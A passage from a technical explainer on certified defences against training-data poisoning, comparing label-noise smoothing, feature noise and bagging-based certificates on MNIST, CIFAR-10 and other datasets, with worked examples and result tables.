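Here yᵢ′ is the i-th label after the defender adds noise. The average splits into a product because the noise on each label is independent, and each factor is easy to calculate because a label has only two possible values. The defender has to find only one number, the t that makes the product smallest, and Newton's method does this quickly.

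Suppose 1,000 training labels are all 1, each with weight 1/1,000, and q is 0.3. At the best t, each label contributes a factor of about 0.917, and the product is about 10⁻³⁸. No amount of sampling could establish a probability that small. The formula for r then certifies 126 flips. An attacker would need about 500 flips to overturn this vote, so the certificate is valid but covers only about a quarter of that number.

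The calculation involves no random draws, so these certificates have no failure probability. Rosenfeld called the result "the first truly guaranteed randomized smoothing certificate". The computation needed for a prediction grows in proportion to the number of training examples. On most of the datasets, certifying an input took about as long as classifying it with a neural network.

When the Chernoff bound is too weak to show which label has the majority, the algorithm still predicts a label from the sign of the best t, but gives the prediction a certificate of 0. The prediction might not match the true majority vote.

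### Five datasets

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with two classes and two tasks with ten. The two-class tasks were MNIST 1/7, which contains only the 1s and 7s from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits; Dogfish, which contains photographs of dogs and fish; and IMDB, which contains positive and negative film reviews. The ten-class tasks were the full MNIST collection and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs.

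For each dataset, the table gives the highest certified accuracy that any of several tested noise levels reached at a given number of flips, so a defender who has to choose the noise level q in advance might do worse. The last column gives the accuracy of a constant classifier.

| Dataset | Training examples | Labels flipped | Best q | Certified accuracy | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
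| MNIST 1/7 | 13,007 | 500 (3.8%) | 0.3 | 74.7% | 50% |
| MNIST 1/7 | 13,007 | 2,000 (15.4%) | 0.475 | 63.8% | 50% |
| Full MNIST | 60,000 | 100 (0.2%) | 0.0125 | 52.1% | 10% |
| Full MNIST | 60,000 | 500 (0.8%) | 0.05 | 20.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 100 (0.2%) | 0.012 | 62.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 400 (0.8%) | 0.012 | 12.0% | 10% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 25 (1.4%) | 0.0001 | 80.8% | 50% |
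| Dogfish | 1,800 | 100 (5.6%) | 0.0001 | 51.7% | 50% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25 (0.1%) | 0.1 | 64.7% | 50% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 100 (0.4%) | 0.01 | 53.9% | 50% |

The results for MNIST 1/7 are the strongest. Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked an ordinary neural network trained on the same task. With no attack, the network classified 99.1 per cent of test images correctly, against 94.5 per cent for the smoothed classifier. With 500 flips aimed at each test image, the network's accuracy fell to 46.7 per cent, well below the smoothed classifier's guaranteed 74.7 per cent. With 100 flips, the network's accuracy was 91.6 per cent, above the smoothed classifier's guaranteed 89.2 per cent. A better attack might have reversed that order; Rosenfeld and colleagues describe theirs as rudimentary.

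The contrast between the undefended and smoothed classifiers is sharpest on Dogfish. There, 23 or fewer flips were enough to change the undefended network's answer on over 99 per cent of test images, while the smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3 per cent. The two models used different pre-trained networks, so some of the gap may come from the features rather than the smoothing.

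On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stays at 50 per cent or more up to 175 flips, and above the 10 per cent of random guessing up to 427 flips, a little under 1 per cent of the training set. The paper gives q = 0.12 for the first figure, but that figure matches its detailed results for q = 0.012, so 0.12 is probably a misprint.

The certificates for film reviews are weak. Without an attack, the smoothed classifier gets about 79 per cent of reviews right at every noise level, but at q = 0.01, 63 per cent are both right and certified against a single flip. By 200 flips, certified accuracy at every noise level is below the 50 per cent guaranteed by a classifier that calls every review positive.

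The best noise level also varies, from 0.475 to 0.0001. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the more easily a few flips can change the ordinary classifier's answer, the less noise the defender should add, because noise soon reduces such a classifier to guessing. With little noise, each flip is harder to certify against, so the vote has to be extremely lopsided. At q = 0.0001, a certificate of 23 flips requires the losing side's share to be around 10⁻¹⁸⁵. Rosenfeld and colleagues used high-precision software to calculate such numbers, and noise levels below 0.0001 took too much computation.

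They also attacked their own classifier by flipping the labels that move the score furthest towards the wrong answer. On MNIST 1/7, its accuracy under this attack was within 10 percentage points of the certified accuracy, and closer at lower noise levels. On that task, at least, the certificates don't greatly understate how robust the classifier is.

### Where the features came from

All these results depend on features that the attacker could not influence. For MNIST 1/7, a small neural network learned 50 features from the other eight digits. For Dogfish, a network learned the features from ImageNet with all the dogs and fish removed. The features for film reviews were averages of word vectors that Google had trained on news articles. If somebody had poisoned any of that data, the certificates would not have revealed it.

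For full MNIST and CIFAR-10, the features were extracted from the images without using labels. An attacker who can only flip labels can't affect such features, so this is the safer choice. It lowered accuracy a lot on full MNIST, where 30 simple features gave a certified accuracy of only 57 per cent against one flipped label.

The certificate therefore covers only the last step of learning, in which a linear rule assigns labels to features that already exist. This is a reasonable model of a company that adapts a downloaded, pre-trained network with its own labels, but it is much less relevant to one that trains the whole network on the suspect data. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that learning features from poisoned labels could make the classifier worse.

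### An exact answer for linear rules

Once the weights are fixed, a defender can certify the ordinary least-squares classifier without any noise. Flipping a label changes the score by exactly that label's weight, so the best attack flips the most damaging labels first. The defender sorts the labels in that order and counts how many flips it takes for the score to cross ½. For the bank's applicant on 58, it takes two, so the exact certificate is one flip. Smoothing with q = 0.1 does worse here, because the Chernoff bound guarantees only that the vote share is at least about 0.80, which is too low to certify even one flip.

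This makes the experiments look more like a demonstration of a general method than the best way to protect a linear classifier. The smoothing bound doesn't need a linear rule, but least squares was the case in which it was practical to compute.

More recent work finds exact answers for neural networks too. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) does so for sufficiently wide networks by expressing the attacker's choice of labels as an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such problems can take a long time to solve. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) give the first exact certificate for neural networks that is computable in polynomial time.

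They also use it to improve a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate covers up to 26.5 per cent more label flips than when the defender treats each model as a black box, and the vote needs a hundredth as many parts.

### Did the paper cover replacing attacks?

Hanneke and colleagues write that Rosenfeld and colleagues demonstrated robustness to label flipping and "also showed" that smoothing can handle replacing attacks. Two of Hanneke's co-authors, Amin Karbasi and Mohammad Mahmoody, had described the work more narrowly a year earlier in a paper with Gao. They credited Rosenfeld and colleagues with introducing smoothing against instance-targeted poisoning and with results on label flipping, without mentioning replacement.

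Other papers limit the result to labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write that Rosenfeld had not considered attacks that modify the training data, evidently meaning the inputs. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, say the method defends against label flipping but "can be generalized" to changes in both features and labels.

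Rosenfeld and colleagues vary in how broadly they describe their result. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, they propose a strategy for certifying classifiers against "general data poisoning attacks" and present label flipping as one instance of it. In the abstract of another version, they claim only a defence against label flipping. In their conclusion, they leave for later an extension that adds noise to the input features, which could protect against more general poisoning. Rosenfeld later called the label-flipping algorithm a "first step and proof-of-concept" and credited follow-up work with extending the idea to backdoor attacks and general poisoning.

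They proved the bound for label flips and the deterministic certificate for least-squares classifiers. For replacement attacks, they provided only a recipe. Their general guarantee holds for any function and any noise, so a defender could add noise to inputs as well as labels, calculate the KL divergence that r replaced examples cause, and put it into the same bound. They gave no certificate for replaced examples, no algorithm for computing one and no experiment that tests one. Hanneke and colleagues are right if they mean that the recipe could cover replacement.

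Rosenfeld and colleagues also claim to defend against attackers who leave a training image's label alone but alter the image slightly, so that its features no longer match the label. They argue that this is theoretically equivalent to changing the label, and that their defence is therefore the first certified defence against such attacks too. Their proof doesn't support this, because altering an image changes a row of X, which can change the weight of every label, and the certificate depends on those weights staying fixed.

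Applying the recipe to replacement attacks would also remove what made the algorithm practical. Noise on the inputs changes X in every run, so the weights change too and the score is no longer a fixed weighted sum of independent labels. The defender then can't use the Chernoff product and has to go back to training many models and counting their votes. Jia and colleagues did this to get a baseline for their own method, and they note that the generalized version is the same as the one that follows from Wang and colleagues' work on backdoors.

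## Can noise on features and labels protect against whole replaced examples?

In principle, adding noise to both the features and the labels of the training set would protect against replacement, because a replaced example differs from the original only in its features and label. This is difficult because a single replacement can change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and the noise has to hide the whole change.

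### Counting changed entries

Wang and colleagues combine every feature and label in the training set, plus the features of the test input, into one long list of entries. Before each run, every entry keeps its value with probability β and otherwise changes to one of its other possible values, chosen uniformly at random. The certificate is the number of entries an attacker could change anywhere in the list without changing the vote.

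The list includes the test input because the method is meant to stop backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and changes their labels to a target label. The trained model then predicts that label for test inputs that contain the trigger.

Suppose the bank records incomes only as low or high, so each record has two entries with two possible values each. With β = 0.8, a prediction is safe against one changed entry if its vote share is above 0.875, and against two if it is above about 0.969. Replacing a record can change both entries, so protecting against one replacement requires the higher vote share.

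As more entries are changed, the vote has to become extremely lopsided. The table shows how small the losing side's share must be when each entry has two possible values.

| Entries changed | Losing share must be below, β = 0.9 | Losing share must be below, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.0062 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.00069 | 0.094 |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.017 |
| 785 | about 10⁻⁶⁰² | about 10⁻¹¹⁷ |

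Wang and colleagues tested the method with β = 0.9 on telling 1s from 7s. They trained 10,000 small networks on noisy copies of the same 100 images, with every pixel rounded to black or white, and classified 1,000 other images. For 36 per cent of those 1,000 images, the vote was correct and certified against two changed entries.

This experiment could not have certified any prediction against more than two changes. Even if all 10,000 networks agree, the losing side's true share could plausibly be as high as 0.0014, and certifying three changes requires a share below 0.0007.

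A certificate for two changed entries doesn't cover even the smallest backdoor of the kind described above. That backdoor changes three entries: one pixel of a training image, that image's label and the same pixel of the test image. Wang and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible in theory, but that existing smoothing methods have "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

Rounding the pixels to black or white also made certification easier. At β = 0.9, certifying a single changed pixel requires a losing share below about 0.0002 with 256 shades of grey, compared with 0.056 with only black and white. With 256 shades, the noise rarely produces the particular shade the attacker chose, so it does little to hide the change.

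### From entries to examples

An example with d features and a label has d + 1 entries. A certificate for F changed entries therefore protects against

⌊F / (d + 1)⌋ replaced examples

where the brackets mean rounding down. For MNIST, d + 1 is 785, so a certificate for 1,000 entries protects against one replaced image, and a certificate for 784 protects against none. Protecting against 50 replaced images takes a certificate for 39,250 entries.

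Apart from the rounding, the conversion doesn't weaken the guarantee. Lee and colleagues proved that with this kind of noise, the bound depends only on how many entries change, not which ones. Changing every entry of one image is as hard to certify against as changing one pixel in each of 785 images.

Jia and colleagues used this conversion to compare the noise method with their own, which trains each model on a small random selection of the data. They used all 13,007 training images of 1s and 7s, flipped each entry with probability 0.3 and trained 1,000 networks. With 50 poisoned images, the noise method's certified accuracy was zero, while their own method's was 96.95 per cent.

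The noise method would also have scored zero against a single replaced image. At that noise level, even with 1,000 unanimous votes, the method certifies a prediction against fewer than ten changed entries, and replacing one image can change 785. Jia and colleagues explain that smoothing was designed to certify against changes to features and labels, not to count replaced examples.

Adding more noise would not solve the problem. To certify one replaced image from 1,000 unanimous votes, the defender would have to flip each entry with a probability of about 0.48. At that level the data would be almost completely random, so the networks would be very unlikely to agree. Training a million networks would lower the required probability only to about 0.46.

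Some of the weakness comes from the bound, which has to allow for the worst possible learner. Lee and colleagues trained a network on noisy images and used the same kind of noise to certify against changes to the test image alone. They could take 100,000 votes per image because every vote came from the same network. Certified accuracy on black-and-white MNIST digits was 92.1 per cent against one changed pixel, 77.4 per cent against two and 9.7 per cent against seven. When they tried every possible two-pixel change, 92.6 per cent of images were classified correctly under all of them. The smoothed classifier was therefore much safer against two-pixel changes than its certificates showed, but nobody can run such an exhaustive check on a replaced training image.

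The certificates also take a lot of computation. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) estimates that the table of certificates for Wang and colleagues' method would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the full MNIST training set.

### Measuring the size of the changes

Weber and colleagues measure how far the attacker moves the training inputs instead of counting changed entries. Their method, RAB, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training input and leaves the labels alone. All the training inputs together form one long vector, so the formula that Cohen and colleagues proved for a single image applies to the whole set. If the attacker changes the i-th input by δᵢ, the prediction is safe as long as

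√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the size of the change, and p_A and p_B are bounds on the vote shares of the top two labels. If the attacker adds patterns of equal size to r inputs, each pattern can be as large as the right-hand side divided by √r. Poisoning four times as many inputs halves the size that the certificate covers.

With two labels, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 unanimous models, the right-hand side is about 1.23. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that covers the following attacks on MNIST images:

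| Change to each poisoned image | Size | Poisoned images covered |
|---|---|---|
| A faint pattern | 0.1 | 151 |
| One pixel changed by half its range | 0.5 | 6 |
| One pixel changed from black to white | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel changed from black to white | 28 | 0 |

Weber and colleagues also derive a bound for uniform noise, which depends on how much the noise distributions overlap before and after the attack. Moving one pixel of one training image by half the width of the noise range rules out a certificate, however large the vote margin. Gaussian noise gives larger certificates, so they used it in their experiments.

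The guarantee compares a model trained on images with triggers to one trained on the same images without them. Both training sets contain the attacker's false labels, and the guarantee assumes that the test image carries the trigger in both cases. The certificate therefore shows only that planting the trigger in the training images did not change the prediction. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the system can still be vulnerable to label flipping.

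Networks trained on noisy images tend to do badly on clean test images, so RAB also adds noise to the test image. Each network has a fixed noise pattern, generated from a hash of the network's file (a number computed from the file's contents). The pattern is therefore part of how that network classifies images, and the proof still holds. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding this noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20 to about 80 per cent.

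For nearest-neighbour classifiers, like the one the bank uses, Weber and colleagues calculate the vote shares without sampling. They round the distance between the test input and each noisy training input to one of 200 levels. The noise on each training input is independent, so the algorithm can efficiently add up the probabilities of every combination of labels among the K nearest. With K = 3, certifying one input took 2.5 seconds. The running time grows with the square of the number of training examples, or linearly when K = 1.

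The table gives the results for a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1. The last two columns cover only test inputs on which the attack fooled an ordinary model, so an ordinary model would score zero in both. Spambase is a collection of emails, each described by 57 numbers.

| Data and model | Accuracy without attack, ordinary model | Accuracy without attack, RAB | Accuracy under attack, RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB |
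|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neural network | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette, neural network | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |
| Spambase, nearest neighbour | 98.7% | 98.4% | 54.6% | 36.4% |
| MNIST, nearest neighbour | 83.2% | 77.3% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbour | 22.0% | 18.8% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

RAB reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no attack, but it certifies at most a quarter of the attacked images. Weber and colleagues also used pre-trained neural networks and only fine-tuned them on the poisoned data, using 0.1 per cent of the training images for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certificates don't cover the pre-training data.

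Methods without guarantees sometimes did better than RAB. On MNIST, a filter that looks for unusual clusters in the network's internal activity got 64.3 per cent of the attacked images right, while RAB got 41.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, RAB did better than all three filters in the comparison.

### Bounded changes and replacements

Recent papers distinguish the attacks RAB covers from replacement attacks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calls an attack bounded if there is a limit on how far each poisoned example can move from the original, and unbounded if the attacker can insert arbitrary data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also treats replacement as a separate threat, in which the new points can be unrelated to the ones they replace.

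Replacing an image is also a bounded change, because pixel values have limits. No two MNIST images are more than 28 apart, so a certificate for a total change of 28 would cover one replaced image, at least if its label stayed the same. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* limits replacements to a bounded region, which can be the entire input space. The paper analyses the training computation itself, so it doesn't need noise to hide the change.

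Smoothing cannot realistically certify a distance of 28. With σ = 0.5, the losing side's share of the vote would have to be around 10⁻⁶⁸³. Certifying that distance from 1,000 unanimous votes would require a σ of more than 11, which is over eleven times the full range of a pixel.

The bank has the same problem with a single feature. Its attacker replaced a borrower earning 75 with one earning 43, a change of 32. With noise of σ = 5 on the incomes, certifying against that change requires a losing share below 8 × 10⁻¹¹. With σ = 25, a losing share of 0.1 would be enough, but noise that large scrambles incomes that range only from 20 to 75. The attacker also changed the label from "repaid" to "defaulted", which noise on incomes can't hide.

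The defender has to add enough noise to erase a replaced example in order to hide it. Since the defender doesn't know which example the attacker replaced, every example needs that much noise. Leaving some examples out of each training run instead hides those examples completely and adds no noise to the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method that trains each model on a small random selection of the training set and also adds noise to the selected examples. On MNIST, the noise helped when the attacker could change only one pixel per poisoned image. With 1 per cent of the training set poisoned, certified accuracy was 46 per cent with noise and zero with selection alone.

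When the attacker could change poisoned images arbitrarily, the noise lowered certified accuracy. With 0.53 per cent of images poisoned, it was 61 per cent with selection alone and 39 per cent with the same amount of noise as before. Selection alone was already better when the attacker could change only eight pixels per image.

The results were less clear on EMBER, a malware-detection dataset. A smaller amount of noise helped against arbitrary changes once more than 0.15 per cent of the training set was poisoned. At 0.2 per cent, certified accuracy was 30 per cent with noise and selection, and 15 per cent with selection alone, tuned to about the same ordinary accuracy. Noise may therefore improve on selection in some cases, but there is little evidence that it can protect against replacement on its own.

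### Attacks that noise does suit

Noise on features is better suited to attackers who make small changes to many examples. If an attacker can alter every image slightly, a certificate that limits the number of altered examples is useless, but a bound on the total size of the changes can still apply. With the total of 1.23 from the example above, an attacker could change all 13,007 images of 1s and 7s by about 0.01 each without affecting the prediction.

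Clean-label attacks and backdoor attacks with faint triggers fit this description. In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes changes too small for a person to notice and leaves the labels alone, so the poisoned examples look correctly labelled. The attacker can't use an arbitrary replacement, because somebody checking the data might spot it.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add Gaussian noise to the training images and then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. The classifier can then train on images that look almost normal. Hong et al. trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models in 1.7 days on one graphics processor, at 15 seconds each. Accuracy without an attack ranged from 92 to 58 per cent, depending on the amount of noise.

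The defence also worked well against real attacks. In one test, the attacker knew the pre-trained network that the defender was fine-tuning. Light noise cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 4 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 93.5 to 93.3 per cent. This protection was measured rather than guaranteed, and Hong and colleagues found that a single training run could be enough to get it.

The certificates cover changes much smaller than replacing a whole image. With σ = 0.25, even if 10,000 models all agree, the certificate covers a total L2 change of only about 0.8. If the attacker spreads that change evenly over 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each image can change by about 0.036, far less than turning one pixel from black to white.

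For backdoors, the defender can also use one kind of randomness for the training data and another for the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) provides a general way to combine the resulting guarantees. Its certificates set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker can add or remove and how large the trigger on the test input can be. Gaussian noise on the test input protects against the trigger. For the training data, the paper uses either noise added during training or a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, and it demonstrates both on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

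## How does training on random subsamples certify against replacement?

Noise that erases whole examples works better against replacement than noise on individual pixels and labels, which fails because it has to hide every entry the attacker changed.

### Overwriting whole examples

Suppose that before each run the defender keeps each training example with probability a and otherwise overwrites it with a blank record. Take a clean training set and a poisoned one that differ in r examples. With probability (1 − a)ʳ the defender keeps none of those r, and then the two sets look the same to the learner. The total variation distance between the two noisy distributions is therefore 1 − (1 − a)ʳ, and the simple smoothing bound protects the prediction as long as

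margin > 2(1 − (1 − a)ʳ)

This formula doesn't depend on the number of features, because the blank covers the whole training example. Hiding a replaced image with 784 pixels is therefore no harder than hiding a single flipped label.

Blank records carry no information, so the defender can leave them out, and each run then trains on a random selection of the examples. Chen and colleagues call this binomial selection. For attacks that keep the training set's size fixed, their certificate is the formula above with a as the selection probability.

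### The certificate for bagging

Jia and colleagues analysed bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating), a slightly different way of selecting examples that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The defender draws each subsample of k examples from the training set with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once. Other researchers had proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning in 2011, but without a guarantee.

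If the attacker has replaced r of the n examples, a single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, and a whole subsample misses them with probability (1 − r/n)ᵏ. Write t for the chance that a subsample contains at least one:

t = 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ

The worst case is easy to describe. Before the attack, every run that drew one of the r original examples voted for the winner. After it, every run that draws one of the replacements votes for the runner-up. The winner loses t and the runner-up gains t, so the prediction holds as long as 2t is below the margin. Solving for r gives

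r < n(1 − (1 − margin/2)^(1/k))

For MNIST, n is 60,000. With k = 100 and a margin of 0.9, the right-hand side is 357.6, so the certificate covers 357 replaced images.

The Neyman–Pearson search can't improve on the total variation bound here, because every subsample that could have come from either training set is equally likely under both, and every other subsample is possible under only one of them. The bound is also the best possible for noise that is uniform over a box.

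Suppose each run draws three of the bank's ten records and copies the outcome of the drawn borrower whose income is closest to the applicant's. For the applicant with an income of 70, the vote share for repayment is 0.845 and the margin is 0.69. One replaced record appears in 27.1 per cent of subsamples, so certifying against it requires a margin above 0.542. Two replaced records appear in 48.8 per cent, which would require a margin above 0.976. The certificate is therefore 1, and it covers an invented borrower with any income and either label. It also covers any reordering of the file, because each draw is equally likely to pick any record.

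### Deletions, insertions and mixtures

Jia and colleagues derive separate conditions for attackers who only delete examples and attackers who only insert them. With deletion, no training run can contain a planted example, so the winning label can lose votes but the runner-up can't gain any, and the condition is weaker. With insertion, all the original examples remain but make up a smaller share of the training set. The last column again uses n = 60,000, k = 100 and a margin of 0.9.

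| Attack on r examples | The prediction holds while | Largest r |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 2 − 2(1 − r/n)ᵏ < margin | 357 |
| Insert | (1 + r/n)ᵏ − 1 < margin | 386 |
| Delete | 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ < margin | 1,365 |

A defender who suspects that an attacker has already planted examples needs the condition for deletion, the reverse change. In this case, the prediction would be safe even if an attacker had planted 1,365 of the 60,000 images.

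For an attacker who can mix all three changes, Jia and colleagues count the size of the larger training set minus the number of examples the two sets share. A replacement therefore counts once, whereas in the symmetric difference it counts twice. If the poisoned set has n′ examples, the condition is

(n′/n)ᵏ − 2((max(n, n′) − r)/n)ᵏ + 1 < margin

and it has to hold for every n′ from n − r to n + r. Checking each n′ turns out to be unnecessary. Jia and colleagues show that the left-hand side is largest at n′ = n whenever r is at most n(1 − (1/2)^(1/(k−1))), and no certificate can be larger than that, because it would need a margin above 1. Pure replacement is therefore always the worst case. In their experiments, the curves for replacement and for mixed attacks coincide.

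### When the bound is tight

Jia and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger r from the vote shares alone. Let p₁ be the lower bound on the winner's vote share, p₂ the upper bound on the runner-up's, and c the number of labels. The theorem assumes that

- p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1,
- p₁ + (c − 1)p₂ ≥ 1, and
- p₁ and p₂ are whole multiples of 1/nᵏ.

The two inequalities ensure that some set of vote shares fits the bounds, with no other label ahead of the runner-up. With two labels, they force p₁ + p₂ = 1. The remaining condition is needed because there are nᵏ equally likely subsamples, so every vote share is a multiple of 1/nᵏ. If that condition fails, the full certificate rounds p₁ down and p₂ up to the nearest such multiple before taking the margin.

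Chen and colleagues leave out this rounding and say that doing so makes their bound tighter. For MNIST with k = 100, the rounding step is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁸, so the difference does not matter in practice.

Under these assumptions, for any r above the certificate, there is a base learner that fits the bounds and a poisoned training set with r changes for which the winner loses or ties. The learner in the proof changes its answer whenever its subsample contains any poisoned example.

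If an attacker replaces the borrower on 75 with an invented defaulter on 70, every run of the bank's learner that draws the new record predicts default. The vote share for repayment falls from 0.845 to 0.574, exactly the minimum that the certificate guarantees.

Most neural networks are probably less fragile than this, since one bad image among a hundred won't always change the answer. A defender who knows how the base learner responds to poisoned examples can therefore certify more, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues did for label flips.

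### From a thousand models to a certificate

With 60,000 images and k = 100, there are far too many subsamples to compute a vote share exactly. Jia and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Draw N subsamples of k examples and train a model on each.
2. For each test input, count how many models predict each label.
3. Use the Clopper–Pearson method to compute a lower bound on the winner's vote share and an upper bound on every other label's. Cap the runner-up's upper bound at one minus the winner's lower bound.
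4. If the winner's lower bound is higher than the runner-up's upper bound, use binary search to find the largest r that satisfies the condition. Otherwise, abstain.

The defender uses the same N models for every test input, so the procedure applies the Bonferroni correction across the inputs and, for each input, across the labels. The bounds hold for all labels at once, so the defender doesn't need a separate batch of models to guess the top label.

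With α = 0.001 and MNIST's 10,000 test images and ten labels, each bound may fail with a probability of at most one in a hundred million. This strict limit weakens the certificates only slightly. If all 1,000 models agree, the estimated margin is still 0.963, which certifies 393 replacements when k = 100. The table shows how the number of certified replacements depends on N.

| Number of models, all in agreement | Replacements certified (MNIST, k = 100) |
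|---|---|
| 100 | 241 |
| 1,000 | 393 |
| 10,000 | 412 |
| Exact vote share of 1 | 414 |

With subsampling, a defender gets most of the available certificate from a clear majority, and training more models after the first thousand adds almost nothing. Each additional flip certified under label noise, by contrast, required a vote many times more lopsided than the last.

The computation is practical, at least for small images. Zhang and colleagues report that 1,000 MNIST models took about 16 hours to train on one graphics processor, and that a table listing the certificate for every possible vote count took another 16 seconds. They also note that the failure probability covers a fixed number of predictions, so the defender has to train a new set of models after making that many. Models trained on a fixed partition of the data don't need to be retrained for this reason.

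### How large should a subsample be?

The choice of k sets a trade-off. A model trained on more examples is more accurate, but it is also more likely to have seen a poisoned one. These are the consequences for MNIST:

| Subsample size k | Subsamples containing at least one of 100 replaced images | Margin needed to certify 100 replacements | Most replacements that 1,000 models can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
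| 10 | 1.7% | 0.03 | 3,816 |
| 30 | 4.9% | 0.10 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 15.4% | 0.31 | 393 |
| 300 | 39.4% | 0.79 | 131 |
| 1,000 | 81.1% | impossible | 39 |

The last column is roughly proportional to 1/k. Even if the vote is unanimous and computed exactly, the certified share of the training set stays below 1 − (1/2)^(1/k), or about 0.69/k. Above that share, more than half of all subsamples contain a replaced example, and in the worst case all of their votes change.

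The bank's file shows both ends of the trade-off. If each run draws a single record, the vote on the applicant on 70 splits evenly, because half the borrowers defaulted. With two to five draws, the certificate is 1. With six or more, the vote for repayment is nearly unanimous, but a replaced record appears in so many subsamples that the certificate drops to 0.

### Results on digits and photographs

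With k = 100 and N = 1,000, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1 per cent on MNIST at 100 poisoned images, which is 0.17 per cent of the training set. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, they used k = 50, for which a margin of 0.35 is enough, and reached 96.95 per cent at 50 poisoned images. They also tested an earlier defence based on differentially private training, which certified nothing at 50 poisoned images.

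Zhang and colleagues repeated the full MNIST experiment with k = 100 and pixels rounded to black or white. Certified accuracy was 94.5 per cent with no poison, 90.8 per cent with 0.13 per cent of the images poisoned and 77.6 per cent with 0.40 per cent. Above 0.66 per cent it was zero, because with subsamples of 100 the bound can't certify against more than 393 poisoned images out of 60,000, the ceiling in the last column of the table. The models hadn't suddenly become worse at that point.

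Certified accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-10, because a network needs more than a hundred small photographs to learn to distinguish ten kinds of object. Jia and colleagues used k = 500, for which 1,000 unanimous models certify against the replacement of at most 65 of the 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues used k = 1,000, which lowers the maximum to 32. An attacker who can replace one training image in a thousand, or 50 in total, is therefore close to the first limit and beyond the second.

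Better features allow smaller subsamples. Jia and colleagues extracted features from the CIFAR-10 images with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, then trained the base models on those features with k = 100. This raised certified accuracy considerably and increased the maximum certificate from 65 to 327. The guarantee then assumes that nobody has poisoned the pre-training data, the same assumption the label-flipping defence made about its features.

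Bagging on the raw images needs no such assumption, because each model learns its own features from its subsample. Although bagging covers arbitrary replacements, it can also give a stronger guarantee against label flips than the defence designed for them. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on full MNIST, bagging with a little label noise and k = 50 had 89.2 per cent ordinary accuracy, and 38.9 per cent certified accuracy with 0.83 per cent of the labels flipped. The label-flipping defence had less than 60 per cent and less than 20 per cent respectively. Bagging without label noise did better than bagging with it.

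All these figures assume that the attacker can tailor the poisoned training set to each test image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) gave the first certificate for general bagging against an attacker who must choose one set for all test images, in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. The certificate bounds how many predictions one attack can change at once. They compute this bound by solving an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables.

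### Three ways to select examples

Chen and colleagues showed in 2020 that bagging is one of a family of selection schemes that give certificates. Their theorem requires that the attack change the probability of selecting any given clean subset by at most a constant factor. They compare three schemes that meet this condition. The table gives each scheme's certificate for the running MNIST example and the chance that a selection misses all r replaced examples, where k is the average number of examples selected.

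| Scheme | Chance of missing all r | Replacements certified |
|---|---|---|
| Choose k different examples | C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) | 357 |
| Draw k with replacement | (1 − r/n)ᵏ | 357 |
| Choose each example with probability k/n | (1 − k/n)ʳ | 358 |

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The formulas in the last two rows differ only in that k and r are swapped, so binomial selection certifies more than bagging exactly when r is larger than k.

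The choice of subsampling scheme matters far less than the choice of k, the subsample size. The schemes differ mainly on easy tasks, where tiny subsamples are enough. With ten images per subsample on the task of telling 1s from 7s, certified accuracy reached zero at 868 replacements for binomial selection, 857 for bagging and 855 for choosing ten different images. On full MNIST and CIFAR-10, the three schemes performed almost identically.

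Another problem is that small subsamples often lack some classes. If the ten digits are equally common, a random selection of ten images contains all of them only about once in 2,800 tries. A model trained without any 4s can't vote for that digit, and models trained on different selections favour different digits. Chen and colleagues therefore give more weight to the rarer labels in each subsample during training. This doesn't affect the certificate, because the weighting uses only the subsample and the proof allows any base learner.

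### What the defender knows about the attack

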